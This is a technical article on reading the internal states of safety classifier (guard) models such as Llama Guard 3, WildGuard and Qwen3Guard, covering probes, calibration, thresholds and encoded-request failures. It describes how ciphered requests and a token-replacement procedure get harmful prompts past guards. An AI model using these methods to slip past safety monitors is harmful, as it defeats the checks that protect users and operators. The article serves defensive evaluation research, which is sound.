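# Reading the internal states of safety classifiers that answer only in a fixed format

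## How a guard model reaches a verdict and what its fixed format hides

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It runs beside a second model, the protected model, and checks the prompts users send to that model, its responses, or both. Some guards also check trajectories, the records of an AI agent's messages and tool calls. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, describes a guard as a classifier with one job; it doesn't converse with users or complete tasks for them. An operator can add a guard without changing the protected model. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports that guards have become the main open-source defence for chat and content moderation. Three families with downloadable weights appear often in the research: Llama Guard from Meta, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners,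 and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen Team.

A guard model's answer is very short, often a single word. This suits a program that has to act on the answer better than it suits an investigator. If someone writes a dangerous request in cipher and the guard labels it "safe", an investigator can't tell from the label whether the guard failed to recover the request's meaning or recovered it and let the request through. The guard's format has no room for an explanation, whereas an ordinary chatbot could at least be asked for one, though its reply might be unreliable. Researchers therefore examine the numbers the guard computes before it produces the label. It is harder to determine whether the information they find there influenced the verdict.

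### One prompt through Llama Guard 3

Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B, which is general-purpose and has eight billion parameters. Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, includes the sample request "I forgot how to kill a process in Linux, can you help?" The request uses a violent verb but isn't about violence, so it is a fair example to trace through the model.

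Before a request reaches the guard model, software inserts it into a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that surround whatever the guard has to check. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows the template. It starts with markers for the beginning of the text and of the user's turn, followed by the task, which is to check for unsafe content in the messages of either the user or the agent. The template then lists hazard categories from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse) and gives the conversation between a pair of tags. The closing instruction is to assess only the last message. The first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict needs a second line with the codes of the violated categories. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, so whatever the model predicts next is its answer.

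A tokeniser cuts all this into tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model replaces each token with a vector of several thousand numbers. From here on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

new *h* = old *h* + what the layer computes

At each position, a layer draws partly on earlier positions and never on later ones, so the vector at the last position can carry traces of the task, the category list and the request. The vector at the last word of the Linux request can reflect the category list, which comes before it, but not the closing instruction, which comes after. What a reading can reveal therefore depends on where the evaluator takes it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took readings at both the last token of the request and the last token of the whole template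 in *Unread or Unenforced?*, a study of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard that later sections return to.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector and takes its dot product with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. The place where the label token falls is the verdict position; in Llama Guard 3 it comes after two line breaks. The verdict score is the difference between two logits there:

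verdict score = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe) = (*u*<sub>unsafe</sub> − *u*<sub>safe</sub>) · *h*

Here *h* is the rescaled final vector and the two *u*'s are the stored vectors for the two labels. The probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe" is *e* raised to the score, so the labels are equally probable at a score of 0, and "unsafe" is about 7.4 times as probable as "safe" at a score of 2. The guard flags the request when the score is above 0, though an operator can choose a stricter or laxer threshold.

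In that equation, the final vector has thousands of dimensions, but the verdict score depends on it along only one direction, the line from the "safe" vector to the "unsafe" vector. Two prompts can differ inside the guard in every other respect and still get the same score. The category codes give an evaluator a little more information, but the guard writes them only after "unsafe". When it misses something harmful, which is when an evaluator most wants an explanation, it outputs only the word "safe".

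### WildGuard and Qwen3Guard

WildGuard answers yes or no to three questions in a set order: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain the second question with the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process. A needless refusal and a helpful answer are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them. WildGuard does not name a category of harm. It also has no chat template in the technical sense, but its developers supply a fixed instruction text that serves the same purpose.

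The version of Qwen3Guard that writes labels classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. It adds a harm category and, for responses, a line on whether the response is a refusal. (A second version scores each token through a classification head attached to the hidden states.) According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team split its training data in two and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by changing the proportion of safe examples. They then marked as controversial the items in the other half on which the two classifiers disagreed. The label is thus a learned prediction that an item is borderline in this sense, not an expression of the guard's own doubt. A user has to decide whether to count controversial items as safe or unsafe, and the choice that scores better depends on the benchmark. On ToxicChat, the 8B model's F1 score, which combines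 the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, is 68.9 if controversial counts as unsafe and 82.8 if it counts as safe. On Aegis, the corresponding scores are 91.4 and 76.0.

### Three restrictions, and what each leaves open

Descriptions of guards as locked to their format run together three restrictions that have different causes and different remedies.

One restriction is the template, which sets only a classification task. But the template is just text, and it can be changed. In *Llama Guard*, the paper on the first version, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) let users rewrite the category list. They also get a separate decision on each category by listing one category at a time. Anyone who runs the weights can remove the template altogether.

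Fine-tuning also restricts the answer. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, always with the same form of answer. This kind of training moves nearly all the probability at the verdict position onto the label words. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a combined label probability well below 1 as a sign that they have read the wrong position. Other words are still possible, because no mask blocks them, but they are very improbable. This restriction is in the weights, so it remains when the template changes. To find out which ciphers their guards could handle, Zhang and colleagues examined the base models instead, assuming that each guard had inherited its base model's abilities.

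Training also shaped what "safe" means. Inan and colleagues took harmful examples, deleted the violated categories from the list in the prompt, and changed the correct answer to "safe". A guard trained this way should pass a violent message if violence is missing from the list. So neither a "safe" verdict on plainly harmful content nor a trace of that harm in the hidden states proves that the guard is faulty.

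The remaining restriction comes from the software around the guard, which can return the written verdict without its score. Ollama's *llama guard3* page documents a way of running the smaller Llama Guard 3 through a chat interface. In its example, the entire reply is "unsafe" and "S2", without the verdict score that the guard computed just before writing it. Evaluators sometimes choose to use only the text. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, runs Qwen3Guard and extracts its labels from the written output by pattern matching.

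What an evaluator can still do depends on the level of access.

| Restriction | Labels only | Token probabilities | Weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template fixes the task | Vary the message, and the category list where the service accepts one | Make the same changes and get a graded score for each | Rewrite or drop the template |
| Training favours the label words | Count how often the label flips across many inputs | Measure the margin between the labels, however lopsided | Read hidden states at every layer, and the logits of words the guard almost never writes |
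| Service returns only the label | Work through the input alone | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Token probabilities are more informative than labels because they show a guard moving towards "unsafe" long before the label changes. But they describe only the end of the computation. The other methods need what is listed in the right-hand column.

### Linear probes and directions

With the weights in hand, an evaluator can record the vector *h* at a chosen layer and position for a few hundred prompts. The usual instrument for testing what *h* carries is a linear probe, a classifier of the simplest kind:

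score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The vector *w* has one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a single number that sets the boundary. The evaluator fits both on prompts with known labels and tests them on prompts left out of the fitting. Zhang and colleagues had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. With vectors of several thousand numbers, a probe can fit 200 labels perfectly even when the labels are arbitrary, so testing on separate prompts is essential.

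A direction is a vector in the same space as *h*. The most common way to compute one is to take the mean of *h* over the harmful prompts and subtract the mean over the harmless ones. The score of a new *h* is its dot product with this difference-of-means direction. A readout is any score of this sort that an evaluator computes from hidden states.

In an invented example, *h* has two numbers, *x* and *y*. Three harmful prompts give (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), with mean (4, 2). Three harmless prompts give (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3), with mean (1, 3). The difference-of-means direction is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). Its dot products with the harmful vectors are 8, 9 and 13, and with the harmless vectors 1, 2 and −3. Its dot product with the midpoint of the two means, (2.5, 2.5), is 5, so setting *b* = −5 puts the boundary there. The resulting probe, 3*x* − *y* − 5, is positive for all three harmful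 prompts and negative for all three harmless ones.

Four new prompts, also invented, are less tidy. The harmful ones, (4, 1) and (3, 5), score 6 and −1. The harmless ones, (3, 2) and (1, 1), score 2 and −3. Two measures summarise how well the probe did:

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5.
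- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. With the boundary at 0 it flags one of the two, a rate of 0.5. Move the boundary up to 3 and the rate falls to 0, while the AUROC stays at 0.75, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Both numbers depend on the test items as well as the classifier, though people often quote them as if they described the classifier alone. Meta reports a false positive rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 on its own English test of responses. Zhang and colleagues tested guards on 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama Guard 3 flagged 23 of them and WildGuard flagged 45. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked responses sentence by sentence and counted a safe response as a false positive if the guard flagged it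 at any point. By that count, Llama Guard 3's false positive rate was 9.86% on one benchmark and 59.41% on another.

AUROC can also be misleading. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts average 86.0 characters and its harmless ones 73.8, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that ranking the prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. A probe that reaches 0.65 on these prompts may therefore be detecting only their length.

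### Readable, used, decided

Suppose a probe passes every such check and separates harmful from harmless prompts that the guard labelled safe. Three claims are then in the air, each stronger than the one before:

1. The information is readable from the guard: someone with access to its activations can recover it.
2. The guard's verdict used the information.
3. The guard "decided" that the content was harmful and did not report it.

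The probe supports the claim that harm can be read from a guard's internal state, but not the claim that the guard's verdict uses that information. In the invented example, suppose the two-number guard has a verdict score of *x* + 3*y* − 20. All six original prompts score below zero, so the guard labels them all safe. The scores also rank the prompts poorly, with the harmful prompt scoring higher in only 4 of the 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.44. The probe separates the same six prompts perfectly. But moving any of the vectors any distance along the probe's direction, (3, −1), leaves the verdict score unchanged, because 1 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0, so this guard's verdict does not use what the probe reads.

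The geometry is harder to inspect in a real guard, because evaluators often read a middle layer and many more layers process the vector before the label appears. A direction that looks unrelated to the label at layer 15 may influence it by layer 32, and one that looks closely related may have no effect. To show that the guard uses a direction, an evaluator has to remove it from the activations or add more of it (steering), then run the remaining layers and see whether the verdict changes. The result still needs careful interpretation, because a crude edit can produce vectors that no ordinary prompt would, and this alone may change the verdict.

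Zhang and colleagues write that their probes establish that harmful content is linearly present at a certain layer and position, but that they have not yet tested the effect of removing the direction. When a probe fails, they record the information as unmeasured rather than absent, because a linear probe can miss information that is spread over several tokens, stored in a non-linear form or held at a layer that was not probed.

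Jiao and Anderson come close to the third claim when they set up their study. They rightly point out that a guard's output cannot show whether the guard never forms the judgment that an action is unsafe or forms it without expressing it. Hidden states that differ between safe and unsafe cases do not resolve this uncertainty, for at least two reasons. First, the judgment in a probe comes from the evaluator, who labelled the training prompts and fitted the boundary. In the invented example, the −5 is nowhere in the guard. Second, the same kind of reading works on models that issue no verdicts. Jiao and Anderson could also read the difference between safe and unsafe tool use inside general-purpose models, and it would be odd to say that those models had reached a safety decision but did not express it. Their training left them with vectors that differ when the situations differ.

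Supporting the third claim would require, at a minimum, evidence of an internal quantity that normally drives the label and changes with the policy stated in the prompt. On the missed items, this quantity would have to be at a level that produces "unsafe" on other items, and some later step would have to override it. A probe score establishes none of these conditions.

The first claim is still useful. If the activations contain information about harm, a better classifier can in principle use it, whether or not the guard did.

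### Content recovery and verbalisation

The verb "decode" causes some confusion in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use it for a guard that has recovered the meaning of an encoded request. Jiao and Anderson describe a readout that "decodes no tokens", meaning that it writes no output. Other researchers translate a model's activations into sentences, which could easily be called decoding as well.

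Content recovery is distinct from verbalisation. The string "ubj gb cvpx n ybpx" is "how to pick a lock" with every letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. If the guard's layers turn those tokens into vectors that resemble the ones for the plain question, content recovery has occurred inside the guard, whether or not a researcher examines it. In verbalisation, a researcher uses a second procedure or a second model to put the guard's activations into words.

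A second model that translates a guard's activations into words may not report what the guard recovered from its input. If a question was written in scrambled letters, the translator might write "a question about picking locks" although the guard recovered nothing, because the activations still carry traces of the letters and the translator can solve the cipher itself. The guard may also have recovered the full question while a weak translator produces gibberish. A fluent description is therefore evidence about both models, and before crediting the guard, an evaluator has to rule out that the translator solved the cipher.

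## Measuring a guard through its output: labels, token probabilities and supplied text

An evaluator who sees only a guard's labels can still choose its inputs. The best approach is to send pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as two agent tool calls that differ only in the action taken, and check whether the label changes. The comparison needs many pairs because a single changed label may be due to a quirk of one sentence.

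*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards judge a response by its own content. In each of 250 pairs, the same safe response followed a safe prompt and an unsafe one, and the guard had to classify the response. The verdict should have been the same both times, but for most guards it often changed with the prompt.

| Guard | Rise in share of responses flagged, in points | Rise in average P(unsafe) |
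|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 | 0.386 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 | 0.292 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 | 0.206 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 | 0.122 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 | 0.138 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 | 0.099 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 | 0.019 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 | 0.008 |

LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma have separate templates for prompts and responses, which probably explains their near-zero results. Qwen3Guard ran in its strict mode, where "controversial" counts as unsafe, so some of its 42 points may be verdicts that changed from "safe" to "controversial". Only the prompt differed within a pair, so the test shows that the prompt changed some of these guards' verdicts on responses, but it can't show what inside the guards produced the change.

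It is hard to build harmless requests that match harmful ones in everything but content. Zhang and colleagues gave WildGuard harmful requests written with combining marks (such as accents attached to the letters), each after a short sentence naming the encoding, and it flagged 25 of 100. It flagged 44 of 100 harmless requests written in ordinary spelling after the same sentence, close to the 45 of 100 it flagged with no added sentence. The closest match is a harmless request with both the sentence and the marks, and WildGuard flagged about 5 of 100 of those. It therefore flagged harmful requests more often under this encoding, by 20 points, but that gap may have little to do with content, because the harmful requests are longer. In the six conditions for which Zhang and colleagues made the calculation, a rule based on length alone could produce a gap of between 21 and 34 points.

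### The verdict score and P(unsafe)

Suppose the evaluator can also read the logits, and at the verdict position they are 3.0 for "safe" and 2.0 for "unsafe". The verdict score is 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0, and the probability of "unsafe" over the two labels is

P(unsafe) = *e*<sup>2.0</sup> / (*e*<sup>3.0</sup> + *e*<sup>2.0</sup>) = 7.39 / 27.47 ≈ 0.27

If a rewording raises the unsafe logit to 2.9, P(unsafe) becomes 0.48. The label is still "safe", but the guard is now close to flagging the request.

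Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculated probabilities this way and ran a more extreme version of the matched-response test. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a single space, and asked guards to classify the response. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after the safe prompts and 16.4% after the unsafe ones. When the prompt was also blank, the probability of "safe" was 98.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that these guards in effect classify the prompt even when the task is to classify the response. Blank responses are unusual inputs, but Lek and colleagues found the same tendency with real responses.

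Qwen3Guard has three labels, so an evaluator must also decide which ones count toward the score. If "controversial" is added to the example with a logit of 2.5, P(unsafe) falls to 0.19, while the combined probability of "unsafe" and "controversial" is 0.49. Either number can serve as the guard's score, but the result is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies which one was used.

### Reading the wrong token

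Extracting these numbers takes one pass through the model and no text generation. The evaluator fills in the guard's template, adds any fixed text before the label, and reads the next-token logits. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong, both of which they discovered through their own failures.

One mistake is to read the label at the first token of the answer. Llama Guard 3 starts with two line breaks, and WildGuard starts with the words "Harmful request:". The label words have almost no probability at that position, but a program can still compare their logits without raising an error. For one guard that blocks almost everything, the safe label always had the higher logit there, so Zhang and colleagues measured a block rate of zero.

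The other mistake is to end the prompt with a space and look up the logits of "yes" and "no". Tokenisers often attach a space to the word that follows it, so " yes" with a leading space and "yes" without one are different tokens with different logits. Looking up the bare words after a space therefore measures a continuation that the guard does not normally produce. The evaluator has to end the prompt at the colon in "Harmful request:" and look up " yes" and " no".

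P(unsafe) can't reveal either error, because its formula divides by the two labels' total probability and ignores every other token. Suppose the logits are again 3.0 and 2.0, but at the wrong position, where a line break has a logit of 15. P(unsafe) is still 0.27, although the two labels together have less than a hundred-thousandth of the probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore check the labels' combined probability, averaged over each run.

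The check takes little compute and every study of this kind should report it, but it can miss some errors. A reading taken at WildGuard's second question, about refusals, would pass because nearly all the probability would also be on "yes" and "no", but it would measure the wrong thing. The average probability on the label tokens can also be high even if the format broke down on a small group of inputs.

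OpenAI's guard gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a written policy before it gives a verdict. Its probabilities are so close to 1 that Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had to set the threshold within 10<sup>−8</sup> of 1 to keep false positives at 1%. At that threshold, numerical noise changed the labels of between 17% and 25% of requests from one run to the next. Karne took a majority vote over three runs.

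### Calibration

P(unsafe) looks like a statement of how likely the content is to be unsafe. Whether it deserves that reading is a question of calibration. A guard is well calibrated if, among the verdicts to which it gives 90% probability, about 90% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence (the probability of the label the guard chose), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

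calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts, split into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 80 verdicts with average confidence 0.95, of which 68 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.85 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The second has 20 verdicts with average confidence 0.60, of which 12 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.60 and there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, or 8%.

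Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error of nine guards on twelve datasets. The lowest average was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. They regard anything above 10% as poor. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. When they plotted the confidence of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on one set of prompts, most verdicts fell between 90% and 100%, far more than the guards' accuracy justified. Error also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a probability of 0.95 from the same guard is more reliable on some traffic than on others.

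Some of the error, though, is underconfidence. On prompts that attackers had built to get past safety training, WildGuard had a high F1 score (92.8%) but a calibration error of 34.9%. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same verdicts, most of the 34.9% must come from WildGuard being right more often than its probabilities implied. Liu and colleagues treat this as a reason to distrust WildGuard's predictions, which seems to me the wrong conclusion.

 

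Evaluators can adjust the probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides both logits by a constant, chosen on data with known labels. With a constant of 2, the example's verdict score of −1.0 becomes −0.5 and P(unsafe) rises from 0.27 to 0.38. The guard's verdicts don't change, because the same label remains more probable. Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The evaluator treats the guard's probabilities for a blank input as its built-in bias and divides its other probabilities by them. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. Dividing the example's 0.73 and 0.27 by 0.905 and 0.095, then rescaling so that they sum to 1, raises P(unsafe) to 0.78. This changes the verdict to unsafe, so the evaluator is now measuring a new classifier built from the deployed guard's output.

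Liu and colleagues found that neither contextual calibration nor temperature scaling worked reliably. On prompts, contextual calibration reduced Llama Guard 3's average error only from 16.1% to 15.4%, and it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling left Llama Guard 3's error unchanged and reduced WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%.

### Thresholds at a fixed false positive rate

Many comparisons need only scores that rank harmful items above harmless ones, not calibrated probabilities. Karne ran each guard on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, after removing conversations marked as toxic, and set each guard's threshold at the score that flagged 1% of these prompts. Cautious and permissive guards can then be compared at the same flagging rate, which their default labels don't allow.

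The thresholds give a 1% false-positive rate only on the prompts used to set them. On a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts. Chance can't explain the difference, since a count of 100 flags in 10,000 prompts would vary randomly by only about 10 either way. Resetting the thresholds on the second collection made them much stricter. Among 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused when bluntly worded and answered when softly worded, Qwen3Guard missed 245 with the original threshold and 330 with the reset one. A detection rate "at 1% false positives" is therefore incomplete unless it names the collection of harmless prompts used to set the threshold.

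At a fixed false positive rate, Qwen3Guard missed 290 of the 344 requests when its third label, "controversial", counted as unsafe, compared with 245 when it did not. Counting the label as unsafe raises the scores of harmless prompts too, so the threshold has to go up.

These tests use the deployed guard's weights and template, but usually not its cut-off. An operator who acts on the written label gets the default threshold's false positive rate.

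### LLaDA-Guard: scoring the content under each label

A conventional guard estimates how probable each label is, given the content. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard to estimate how probable the content is, given each label:

score = log P(content | unsafe) − log P(content | safe)

LLaDA-Guard's base model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text from the tokens on both sides. To score content, LLaDA-Guard puts "unsafe" in the label slot, hides 15% of the content's tokens, and adds up the log-probabilities it assigns to the hidden tokens. It scales this sum up to the full length of the content and averages over three random choices of hidden tokens, then does the same with "safe" in the slot. The score compares the two results, and is positive when the content is more probable as an unsafe text than as a safe one.

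In an invented case, a prompt has 40 tokens and the model hides 6. Their log-probabilities sum to −9.0 under "unsafe" and −9.6 under "safe". Multiplying by 40/6 gives −60 and −64, so the score, their difference, is 4 and P(unsafe) is 0.98. Converting the score to a probability this way assumes that safe and unsafe content are equally common, as they were in the 40,000 training examples. If only 1% of an operator's traffic is unsafe, Bayes' rule subtracts 4.6 from the score and P(unsafe) drops to 0.36. Any guard trained on a balanced mixture needs a similar correction before its probabilities describe real traffic.

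Lek and colleagues report an average calibration error of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, compared with 0.1384 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard. The gap between LLaDA-Guard and Llama Guard 3 is much smaller.

| Dataset | LLaDA-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.0397 | 0.0773 | 0.0799 | 0.1199 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.1601 | 0.0705 | 0.2055 | 0.2688 |
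| XSTest | 0.0534 | 0.0774 | 0.0325 | 0.0790 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.0482 | 0.0741 | 0.0603 | 0.1142 |
| BeaverTails | 0.1418 | 0.2664 | 0.1270 | 0.1199 |
| XSTest-Response | 0.0190 | 0.0248 | 0.0206 | 0.0320 |
| PHTest | 0.1506 | 0.0753 | 0.2382 | 0.2354 |
| Average | 0.0875 | 0.0951 | 0.1091 | 0.1384 |

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest error of these four on three of the seven datasets. Llama Guard 3's error is about half of LLaDA-Guard's on OpenAI Moderation and on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. Qwen3Guard's figures come from strict mode, and treating "controversial" differently would change them. These numbers cannot be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who report an error of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7% for nominally the same guard and dataset. Differences in data preparation, template or binning could contribute to this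 gap.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from scoring the content. Lek and colleagues had the trained LLaDA-Guard weights predict the label directly, and F1 was lower on all five datasets, by 0.2 points on XSTest and 8.8 on BeaverTails. But those weights had been optimised for scoring content, which put direct prediction at a disadvantage. A fairer test would be to train a second copy of LLaDA on the same examples to predict labels. They also give no calibration error for the direct version, so the better calibration could come from the base model or the training data.

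Scoring the content can show how much each token contributes to the result, which a label can't. Lek and colleagues hid one token at a time and recorded how far the unsafe score fell. They then replaced the tokens that had lowered the score most when hidden, and used Qwen3Guard to check whether the rewritten prompt was safe. With up to five rounds of replacement, 60.7% of the prompts passed, compared with 53.0% when they chose the tokens by LLaDA-Guard's attention weights. Scoring the content takes more computation, because two labels and three sets of hidden tokens require six passes, where a conventional guard needs one.

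LLaDA-Guard is a new guard with a more informative output, so its output doesn't reveal anything about Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. To learn how an existing guard processed a request, an evaluator has to work with that guard's weights.

### Scoring text that the evaluator supplies

A guard that doesn't write explanations can still assign a probability to one. The evaluator places a text after the prompt, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probability of each token in the text given everything before it. Unlike verbalisation, this method doesn't use a second model whose own abilities could affect the result.

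*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives a reason to take such measurements seriously. Hu and Levy tested six general-purpose models in two ways. To test grammatical agreement, for instance, one can compare the probabilities a model assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Measuring probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking or better, and the results of the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Guards are an extreme case because they can't answer such questions at all.

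Applied to a guard, the method might work as follows. The evaluator inserts "ubj gb cvpx n ybpx", the enciphered form of "how to pick a lock", into the normal template. After it come two candidate translations in turn, "how to pick a lock" and "how to duck a rock". The candidates have the same word lengths and the same pattern of repeated letters, so a match with the surface of the cipher can't favour one over the other. But "pick a lock" is a much commoner phrase, and the evaluator has to allow for that by repeating the measurement with an unrelated cipher text. These log-probabilities are invented:

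| Candidate | After the real cipher text | After an unrelated one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| how to pick a lock | −14 | −20 | 6 |
| how to duck a rock | −25 | −26 | 1 |

The raw advantage of "pick a lock" is 11, but 6 of that is present whatever text is enciphered. The remaining 5 is the evidence that the guard recovered the content. The guard's strong tendency to start with a label doesn't affect this comparison, because both candidates begin with "how to" and their scores are lowered equally.

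Up to the verdict position, the method runs the guard as deployed, with its own weights and template. After that point the guard processes a continuation that it never writes in service, and fine-tuning may have weakened the link between the meaning it recovers and the words that would express it. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that the guard had not recovered the meaning. A positive result would not show that the guard worked out the match before the candidate was supplied, or that a meaning recovered earlier affected the verdict. Hu and Levy did not test guards, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Karne report trying the method on one.

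### Another template, or more training

An evaluator who has the guard's weights can prompt it with an ordinary chat template and ask it to write out the hidden request. If it does, the ability to do so survived fine-tuning. If it answers "safe", the evaluator learns only that fine-tuning overrode the new instruction. Zhang and colleagues did not try this and relied on the base models instead.

Even a successful answer would show only how the guard's weights behave with an unfamiliar prompt. Removing the task and the category list changes the internal states that the same request produces. The guard might then recover a meaning that it misses in normal use, or miss one that it normally recovers.

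Smaller changes stay closer to normal use. gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy as an input, so changing the policy is an intended use. In Karne's tests, it missed 153 of the 344 requests with a policy modelled on Llama Guard's categories and 172 with one modelled on WildGuard's. The difference is hard to interpret because another of Karne's analyses gives 162 misses for the first policy. The guard was still issuing verdicts under both policies, and Karne doesn't report free answers from Llama Guard 3, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard under a changed template.

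The most forceful option is to fine-tune the guard until it answers questions again. Training on ciphers and their solutions would teach the skill the evaluator wants to test, so the examples should come from unrelated tasks. The base model should go through the same training for comparison. None of Zhang and colleagues, Lek and colleagues, or Karne reports restoring a guard's free answers this way.

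Karne's results show how much a little training can change a guard's verdicts. Using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard for one pass over 2,700 examples, with the verdict token as the only target. In one version, the share of softly worded harmful requests that the guard caught rose from 24% to 98%, but its false positive rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, which use violent words innocently, rose from 0.4% to 11.2%. Training on whole sentences of free text could plausibly change a guard at least as much.

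An evaluator could try to keep the verdicts unchanged during such training. Karne did something similar by penalizing the new guard when its label probabilities on harmless examples moved away from the original's. Two versions with different penalty strengths performed similarly on every outside test, and flagged 95% and 96% of the softly worded requests that the protected model answers. Yet a readout of harm from their hidden states put 69% of those requests above its threshold in one version and 94% in the other. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, it means a retrained guard can reproduce the original's verdicts without sharing its internal states, so an explanation from the retrained guard would not be evidence about the original.

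## Encoded requests: did the guard fail to read them or fail to act?

When a guard answers "safe" to a harmful encoded request, it has either failed to recover the request's meaning (a reading failure) or recovered it and answered "safe" anyway (an enforcement failure). Evaluations usually report the share of attacks that get through, which combines both kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues, who call them capability failures and policy failures, tried to separate them by examining the internal states of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

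Knowing which failure a guard has helps a team decide where to start repairing it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two failures need opposite remedies. After an enforcement failure, more training on verdicts should help, because the content is already in the activations and only the step from content to label is wrong. After a reading failure, that training wouldn't help, and the operator needs a more capable guard or a separate program that decodes requests before they reach the guard. (They cite DecipherGuard, which repairs many of these failures by decoding first.) This contrast is slightly overstated, because training on encoded examples can change the layers that do the reading as well as the final step, so it might teach a guard both to read an encoding and to flag it. An operator can also block all encoded text without reading it.

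### Crossing a probe with the verdict

Zhang and colleagues used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and their 100 harmless counterparts, which are matched by topic so that a probe can't separate them by topic alone. They ran all 200 through each guard in plain text and in 19 encodings: twelve ciphers, two changes of order and five surface encodings, which stay closer to ordinary text than ciphers do. They encoded only the request, not the guard's template. A short sentence before the request named the encoding but included no instruction to decode it.

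A single pass through the guard produces both the verdict and the residual stream at the input to each of the 32 layers. Reading the stream at two positions, the end of the request and the end of the template, gives 64 readings.

At each of the 64 places, they fitted a logistic probe, a linear probe whose score converts into a probability, to the 200 plain-text prompts, then applied it to the encoded prompts without refitting. A probe fitted to the encoded prompts could pick up any difference between the harmful and harmless ones, such as how often some symbol occurs, whereas one fitted to plain text can only use what separated the two groups there. If it still works on encoded requests, the guard has presumably turned them into vectors something like those of the originals. For each encoding, they report the highest AUROC among the 64 places.

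An AUROC describes a whole set of requests, so sorting individual requests requires a threshold. A request counts as readable if its probe score is higher than those of 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding. The encoding and the sentence that names it raise or lower the scores of harmful and harmless requests together, so they can't make a request count as readable on their own. But this threshold also counts a quarter of the harmless requests as readable harm.

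Crossing the two measurements gives four cells for the harmful requests:

| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harm | Blocked on content | Readable but passed (possible enforcement failure) |
| Probe finds no harm | Blocked without being readable (possible reaction to the look of the encoding) | Neither (possible reading failure) |

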